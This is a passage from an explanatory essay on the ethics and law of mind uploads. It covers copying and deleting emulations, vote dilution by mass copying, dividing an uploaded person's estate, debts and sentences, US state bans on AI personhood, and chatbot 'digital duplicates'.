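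Sandberg asks when it is appropriate to "kill" or "revive" an emulation and what status several parallel emulations of one person would have, according to *Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about his paper. Gizmodo reports that he also worries emulations could be instantly erased, edited and illegally copied. Shulman and Bostrom explain why erasure might become routine. Replacing a human worker takes a birth and many years of upbringing, but a company that deletes a digital worker can start a fully trained one at once. If a newer edition earns more on the same hardware, the company has a reason to delete the old one. It might create and delete huge numbers of adults who had lived only briefly but could have lived for centuries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who die young when they could have lived long may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend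 their lives.

Deleting a copy might seem to matter less if many identical ones remain. Kent describes two intuitions about running the same good life repeatedly. According to *replication futility*, running it many times is worth no more than running it once. According to *replication inferiority*, the repeats are worth something, but less than the same number of different lives. Kent finds it hard to avoid thinking that creating a billion identical emulations of one woman would be less good than creating a billion different people. He argues that tiny differences, such as a slightly different shade of red in one copy, can't change this comparison much.

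This may be a good reason to create varied people, but not to delete someone who already exists. If repeating a good life adds no value, repeating a terrible one presumably adds no harm, a result Bostrom found unacceptable in Unification. Anyone who agrees with him about pain should hesitate to say that a copy's life is worthless because another copy is living the same life.

The speed of a program also affects what its rights require. Sandberg asks whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal properly with people outside. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider an upload sentenced to four years in prison for a crime. If it runs a thousand times faster than a brain, it would experience four calendar years as 4,000 years, but would serve four years of its own experience in about a day and a half. They suggest, without arguing for it, that where the length of an experience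 matters, we should count the time as the subject experiences it. By that measure, torturing this upload for an hour of outside time would count as almost six weeks of torture.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also imagine an upload that wants as large a clan as possible. It copies itself, and each copy shares that desire and does the same. If the clan doubled every hour, it would have more than a million members after twenty hours, and they would soon be unable to pay for the electricity they run on. Most of us think that people may decide how many children to have, and many of us also think that society should provide for children whose parents can't. But no society could let these uploads copy themselves freely and also provide for every copy.

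Shulman and Bostrom find the same difficulty with a basic income. If everyone receives an equal payment, a fast-growing digital population could push it below what a human needs to live. Dividing the money according to how much good it does could be worse for humans. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the digital minds would provide 120 times as many months of life. To test whether a restriction on copying would be unfair to software people, they ask whether we would accept it for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably require permits, or a deposit large enough to support each child.

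### One voter and 600,000 copies

Suppose that software people can vote in a country with an electorate of 1,000,000, and that Ben makes 600,000 copies of himself the week before a referendum. Ben and his copies now make up 37.5 per cent of the 1,600,000 voters, and they will almost certainly vote alike. If everyone votes, they need only 200,000 of the other 999,999 voters for a majority, or about one in five. If only 60 per cent of the others vote, Ben and his copies win by 600,001 votes to 599,999 even if all of the others who vote oppose them.

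Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. As one such change, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Ben and his copies would then have one vote between them, or 1/600,001 each, and the total number of votes would remain 1,000,000.

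Sharing one vote seems fair on the day of the referendum, because 600,001 people who think exactly alike contribute no more judgement than one. It seems less fair thirty years later, when some are farmers, some are priests, and they agree about very little. The country could let each copy's share grow with time, but a clan that waited long enough would still get its majority, so the country would also have to limit copying.

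Bostrom and Shulman also allow that the law might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds that came about in another way. The second principle forbids discrimination by origin only in moral status, and they point out that people of equal status needn't receive the same treatment in every respect. Restricting the copies' votes can remove the incentive to make them illegally without denying that their interests count. The same reasoning wouldn't justify torturing them, even if torture would discourage copying more effectively.

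Lawmakers would also have to consider who made the copies. Suppose a thief steals Ben's file and starts 600,000 copies. If Ben automatically had to share his vote with them, he would lose almost all of it through somebody else's crime. It would be fairer to let him keep his vote and treat the copies as newcomers who have to wait for votes of their own, although they didn't choose to be created either.

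## Rights and duties that depend on a past

It would be wrong to torture Ada's upload, whether or not the upload is Ada. It is harder to say whether the upload may live in Ada's house, because any right to the house comes from Ada having bought it years ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* includes moral responsibility and compensation among the practical concerns for which personal identity seems relevant. Property, debt, marriage, parenthood and citizenship seem similar, since each belongs to a particular person because of earlier events.

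Suppose Ada is married and has assets of $900,000, mostly the house, and debts of $300,000 when she arrives at the laboratory. A court has sentenced her to two years in prison for fraud, and she hasn't begun to serve them. After the scan, who owns the assets, who owes the debts, who is married to her husband, and who must serve the sentence?

### Dividing Ada's estate

If Olson is right, a destructive scan kills Ada. Her executor pays the $300,000 out of her assets, and the remaining $600,000 goes to her heirs. Her husband is a widower, and nobody serves the sentence. The upload remembers buying the house but has no more claim to it than Ben has, unless Ada's will leaves the house to the upload. If the scan is harmless, the woman who goes home is Ada. She keeps her assets and her marriage, still owes the $300,000, and still has to serve the sentence.

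Chalmers also finds it natural that the surviving human keeps the possessions, although DigiDave presumably has some rights too. That seems hard to deny, and it is a problem for some theories on which the upload could have been Ada.

On the non-branching view, a single upload after a destructive scan is Ada. It owns the house, owes the money, is still married and has to report to prison. But if the scan is harmless and the laboratory runs the file, Ada no longer exists. Taken literally, this means her heirs may divide $600,000 while a woman with her body and all her memories is still alive. It also means anyone facing prison could avoid it by having a harmless scan and paying somebody to run the file. A follower of Parfit can reply that legal claims should follow relation R, which doesn't require identity. Both successors would then have Ada's claims, and someone would have to decide how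 to divide them.

Under the closest-continuer theory, the house belongs to the woman in the kitchen, as most people would say. If uploads in Leeds and Lyon are equally close to Ada, neither is her, and her heirs receive the $600,000. But if the only difference between them is that the Lyon upload lacks her memory of one visit to the dentist, the Leeds upload is closer and counts as Ada. It then owns the house, is married to her husband and must serve her two years in prison.

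On Lewis's view, two women bought the house together, though nobody could yet tell them apart, and the husband has been married to both since his wedding day. An equal division would give each woman $450,000 of the assets and $150,000 of the debts.

| View | One upload, destructive scan | One upload, human survives | Two uploads, destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material continuity | Heirs get $600,000; the marriage and sentence end | The human keeps everything | Heirs get $600,000; the marriage and sentence end |
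| Survival with a single successor | The upload keeps everything | Heirs get $600,000; the marriage and sentence end | Heirs get $600,000; the marriage and sentence end |
| Closest continuer | The upload keeps everything | The human keeps everything | As above, if the uploads are equally close to Ada |
| Shared stages | The upload keeps everything | Both own, owe and are guilty | Both own, owe and are guilty |
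| Branching identity, or survival as both | The upload keeps everything | Both have a claim and both are guilty | Both have a claim and both are guilty |
| Pattern | One owner, now on a computer | One owner with two instances | One owner with two instances |

Where both successors have a claim, debts are harder to divide than assets. Splitting the debts equally could cheat the bank. It lent $300,000 to one woman with a house, and if it can now collect only $150,000 from each successor, it loses half its money when the Lyon upload goes bankrupt. Courts already handle this problem for people who borrow together by making each of them liable for the full sum while letting the lender collect it only once.

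A marriage can't be divided like this. Ada's husband agreed to marry one woman, and if he preferred one successor, it isn't obvious that the other could insist on being his wife. Parenthood causes less trouble. If Ada had a young son, two people would now remember his birth and love him, and each could owe him a parent's full care, as his mother and father each did before. The difficulty would be settling who decides where he lives.

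### Guilt in every branch

Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses punishment to argue that people can branch. He thinks any account of identity that rules this out is deeply problematic, especially when applied to criminals, because a convict could escape prison by having himself copied. On Walker's account, the Leeds and Lyon uploads are two tokens of the type that committed the fraud, so both are responsible for it.

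This argument is weaker than it looks, because a convict who kills himself also avoids his sentence, and nobody concludes that he must still be alive. Copying is more troubling because the convict seems to lose so little by it. Parfit would say that he has kept everything that matters in survival, which is a reason to punish whoever inherits what matters, even if that person is not the convict.

If both uploads are guilty, the court must also decide how long each should serve. If each served the full two years, two uploads would serve four years for one fraud, and a hundred would serve 200. But if the uploads divided the sentence, Ada could have 24 made and each would be free in a month. Walker's view seems to favour the full sentence for each, because every upload remembers planning the fraud, and if each is as guilty as Ada was, the existence of the others doesn't reduce its guilt.

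Nekhaev (2023), in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, objects to Walker's treatment of people as abstract things. He proposes an account based on the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others. If a delivery driver damages your wall on her rounds, for example, her employer may have to pay for it. On Nekhaev's account, the guilty person need not be the person who committed the act.

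The comparison with an employer supports compensation better than it supports prison. An employer hires the driver, can tell her how to drive, and profits from her work. But if Ada's upload is a new person, it did not exist when she committed the fraud and could not have stopped her. It might reasonably have to return any stolen money it received, as an innocent heir would, but imprisoning it would be much harder to defend.

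A court would probably be unsure whether the upload is Ada. Civil courts usually ask what is more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. If judges could apply these standards to a philosophical question, and thought it 60 per cent likely that the upload was Ada, they would give it the house but would not make it serve the prison sentence. These rulings are consistent because imprisoning an innocent person is a worse mistake than giving her a house. However, they would give rich criminals a reason to undergo destructive scanning. The court could still supervise the upload if the upload was planning another fraud, but it would be responding to the upload's current plans, and could do the same to Ben if he had those plans.

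### One legal person in two places

*Mindclone Technoselves*, a chapter by the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, uses *mindclone* for a digital version of someone's personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. Software called "mindware" produces it from a database called a "mindfile". Rothblatt proposes that the mindclone and the original share a single legal identity.

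After a harmless scan, the woman in the kitchen and her upload would be one legal person, with one house, one set of debts and one husband. This arrangement is the legal counterpart of the pattern view. It also works when the copies look different. Rothblatt (2025) says that multiple revived versions of a person need not look the same. Nobody would have to divide the $900,000, and if the human died, her heirs would receive nothing yet because the legal person would continue.

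Sharing a legal identity is convenient as long as the woman and the upload agree. But if either can act for the legal person, the upload could sell the house without asking her, much as one partner in a firm can bind the others. The upload could also commit a new crime. Imprisoning the woman for it would be unjust, since she didn't commit it on any plausible view of identity, but there would be only one legal person to charge. So the two can't share a legal identity indefinitely. They would need a procedure like divorce to give each a separate name and property, and the courts would again face the problem of dividing Ada's estate.

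Rothblatt would require mindclones to pass tests before receiving this status, rather than grant it to any software that claims to be someone. Those who failed or hadn't finished the tests would be their makers' responsibility, as children are their parents', until they obtained legal identities of their own. She calls software people with their own identities *bemans*, and someone with no original could only be a beman.

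### Ben and Cal start with nothing

Neither Ben nor Cal has an original whose estate could pass to him. On every view in the table, each gets none of Ada's $900,000, owes none of the $300,000 and is innocent of the fraud. Likewise, neither has a claim to any other biological person's property or is guilty of that person's crimes.

Ben does have a past of his own, though. If he borrowed money from a friend in the simulation, he owes it, and if he made a promise to his mother, he ought to keep it. Whether a court outside the simulation would enforce the loan is uncertain, but his obligation doesn't depend on a brain scan. Cal has had only a week to acquire obligations. He may feel guilty about unpaid support for the wife he remembers divorcing, but he doesn't owe anyone that money. If his makers also gave him a memory of stealing a boat, he needn't feel guilty about that either, because the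 theft never happened.

Ben and Cal both need things that most people get through their parents and place of birth. Ben has parents, but if they are software, the law outside the simulation may not recognise them as parents. Cal has no parents. Neither has a nationality, unless living on a computer in a country such as Norway is enough to acquire one. Both also depend on someone to pay for the electricity that runs them.

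Rothblatt (2009) suggests treating each new software person like an immigrant who arrives from cyberspace instead of another country. They could live, work and save, and would have the right to due process. Those who wanted citizenship could earn it by passing a test in real life. This would suit Ben fairly well, since he already knows how to look after himself. It fits Cal less well, because an immigrant normally arrives with a nationality and a history that officials can check. Cal is more like a foundling, although he is 40 and his makers are known. Many countries treat foundlings as citizens by birth. They could do the same for Cal and charge his makers for his support, which would also discourage companies from creating people they didn't intend to support.

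If Olson is right, Ada's upload needs all this too. It remembers voting in a dozen elections, but it would be a new person with no nationality and would have to apply for citizenship, as Ben would. Its makers would owe it support for the same reason Cal's makers owe him support. If the scan left Ada unharmed, some of that duty might fall on her, because she arranged the creation of someone who would want her house and be unable to have it.

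### Settling the claims by rule

The law could settle many of these claims without deciding whether an upload is Ada. She could make a will that leaves everything to whichever upload wakes after a destructive scan. If she does not survive the scan, her executor pays her $300,000 debt and gives the upload the remaining $600,000. If she survives as the upload, it has $900,000 and owes $300,000. Either way, the upload is $600,000 better off than Ben, apart from inheritance tax and any share the law reserves for her husband.

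This works because Ada can pay her debts. Suppose instead that she has $300,000 and owes $900,000. If the upload is Ada, it starts with a net debt of $600,000. If Ada died, her creditors share the $300,000 and lose the rest, and the upload owes nothing. A bankrupt patient would therefore want the courts to agree with Olson. Ada can't settle the matter for her creditors in her will, because they never agreed to the scan.

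A public register might settle who takes over an uploaded patient's property and debts. Before any scan, the patient would have to name a legal successor, who would take over both. If she wanted two uploads, she could divide the property between them, as long as each remained liable for all the debts. Company law already has a similar rule for mergers. The resulting company normally takes on the debts of both companies along with their assets, and judges can apply this rule without a theory of when two companies are identical.

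Stanford Law School's *Who's Who in America* (2018) recommends a similarly simple rule for head transplants. If surgeons attach person A's head to person B's body, A should remain legally alive and B should be legally dead. The chief reason is simplicity, since a legal system that recognised half-persons, or new persons created by grafting, would have to work out their citizenship, assets and liabilities from scratch. The rule agrees with what most people think about brains, whereas a rule about uploads would have no such agreement behind it. A rule about uploads could still be useful without being true, provided that everyone knew in advance what would happen.

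Ownership is partly made of rules, so a new rule can make the upload the owner of a house, but it can't make the upload guilty in the same way. Suppose Ada registers the Leeds upload as the one who will serve her sentence. That settles which upload goes to prison, but if that upload is a new person, it has done nothing wrong, and Ada had no right to agree to prison on its behalf. The simplest solution is to make her serve the sentence before the scan. If she is dying and won't live long enough to serve the two years, it seems better to let the sentence lapse than to risk punishing an innocent person.

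Her marriage can't pass to the upload by registration alone either, because her husband would have to consent. A law could suspend the marriage at the scan and let it resume when both he and the upload confirm it. He could confirm it whether he thought of this as staying with his wife or as marrying someone very like her.

### What the law says now

No register of this kind exists, and present law would treat Ada much as Olson does. Most US states follow some version of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which counts someone as dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Cutting Ada's brain into thin sections would cause both losses. Her property would then pass under her will or, if she had none, under the rules for people who die without one. If the scan were harmless, she would still be alive and no one would inherit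 her property.

The upload's lawyer could argue that the loss wasn't irreversible, because Ada's mental functions resumed on a computer the next day. Stanford Law School makes a related argument about the head-transplant patient, who loses circulation and breathing only until surgeons attach the new body. It points out that we don't declare heart and lung recipients dead, although their original organs no longer work. But this reasoning applies only if the individual who lost the functions is the one who regains them, and the court would have to decide whether that is true of the upload. The Act also mentions the functions of the brain, and Ada's brain, now on microscope slides, can no longer function.

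Killing a healthy patient is a crime in most places even if she asks for it, so a laboratory that scanned Ada destructively while she was alive could face a homicide charge. The first destructive scans would therefore probably happen after legal death, when the person's executor might already be dealing with the estate.

Several US states have also passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence (AI) as a person, starting with Idaho in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars granting personhood to AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals and "environmental elements", but does not change the status of existing companies and municipalities. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other state bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, inanimate objects, weather and several other things. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*,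 describes both laws as reactions to campaigns on behalf of animals, nature and artificial minds. The sponsor of Idaho's law warned her colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves, and brothels staffed by robots.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2025), "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or "any type of machine". The law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, count North Dakota as a fourth state with a ban, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person".

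Tennessee's law would almost certainly apply to Ada's upload, because an upload is a software program whether or not it is also Ada. Utah's law does not define AI, so a lawyer could argue that an intelligence formed over sixty years in a human head is not artificial. But a judge could reply that the upload runs on an inanimate object, and the law excludes inanimate objects too. Utah defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The upload has no body, so it would meet that definition only if it is Ada and she is still human.

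A statute's choice of verb may matter too. Idaho's law says that AI shall not be *granted* personhood. If the upload is Ada, it can argue that it isn't asking for a grant, because it has been a legal person since Ada's birth. The same argument would fail in Utah, where the law also bars officials from *recognising* personhood in AI. Utah's definition of legal personhood includes obligations as well as rights, so if the law covers the upload, a court there couldn't make it repay Ada's debts or serve her sentence.

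All these statutes would be harder to apply to gradual uploading. A woman with silicon in half of her brain is still a living human being with a large prosthesis, and a Tennessee judge would be very unlikely to call her a machine. None of the laws defines a point at which she would become one.

The upload might get around the bar on owning property by using a company. Companies are legal persons in all these states, and Rothblatt (2009) discusses corporate personhood as a legal form for people who move from flesh to software. Alexander and Caviola note that the existing bans do not address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Ada could put her house into a company before the scan and arrange for the upload to manage it, though this would not help with her marriage or her right to vote.

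Some newer bills would block this route. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that an Ohio bill would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts, serving as company executives or marrying. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from being anyone's spouse. Neither bill appears to have become law, and News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* quotes the Ohio bill's sponsor as saying that none of the AI bills in his committee is ready for a vote.

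Alexander and Caviola think all such laws are premature because they rule out every legal status at once, including narrow ones that would make advanced AI systems answerable for harm. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the laws expires or provides for scientific review, and proposes requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a court to declare Utah's law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

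Liebman contrasts two theories of what a legal person is. The orthodox theory counts anything that has legal rights or duties, so a ship can be a legal person. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate entitlements and liabilities, which suggests a compromise that an all-or-nothing ban excludes. A state could let Ada's upload own a house and answer for its own debts while postponing a decision on whether it can marry or vote. Ben and Cal could have the same bundle, but each would first have to buy a house.

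### Duplicates made from records

People can already commission a chatbot that talks like a particular person. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) use *digital duplicate* to mean an AI model that emulates a living, recently dead or historical person. Depending on its training, the model can reproduce signs of that person's psychology, values and way of speaking. Proposed uses include comforting the bereaved, helping with medical decisions and continuing someone's creative work.

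A duplicate of Ada trained on her emails might say "I am Ada" as readily as her upload does, but it would not reproduce the workings of her brain. Hurshman and colleagues treat duplicates as tools. The first tier of their framework rests on harm and proportionality, and the second on four supporting values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value counts depends on the use, so a duplicate that advises Ada's doctors might need different safeguards from one that entertains her friends. The framework protects Ada, whose privacy is at stake and whom the duplicate may misrepresent, and the people who talk to it.

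*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Earp, 2024) considers whether such a system could provide "person extension", a kind of life extension that doesn't need biological continuity. It suggests that on the dominant philosophical accounts, a duplicate may not literally extend anyone's personhood but might still achieve some of what people want from a longer life. If Ada wanted her unfinished book published, for example, a duplicate could help finish it. On relational accounts of personhood, which give weight to ties with others, a duplicate might extend her personhood further, or at least preserve some of the good of those ties.

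These benefits can be real without giving the duplicate a claim to anything. Ada might leave money for its upkeep, as people do for a grave, but the duplicate would not own the money. Rothblatt's definition of a mindclone makes it harder to separate such benefits from a claim, because it requires a database of someone's recollections and attitudes but not a brain scan. If software built from such a database shared Ada's legal identity, a chatbot could become an owner of her house.

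The law will need to distinguish a reconstructed person from a duplicate if anyone tries to pay for reconstructive uploading in advance. Chalmers mentions the idea of keeping a bank account with compound interest to reward whoever eventually rebuilds him from records, though he doubts that our financial system will still matter by then. If Ada left $600,000 on those terms, a company could train a cheap duplicate on her emails, let it talk to the trustees for an hour and ask for the money. The trustees couldn't rely on the conversation, because the duplicate would be designed to sound like Ada. The trust would have to specify what the company must rebuild, and the trustees would have to send someone to inspect it.
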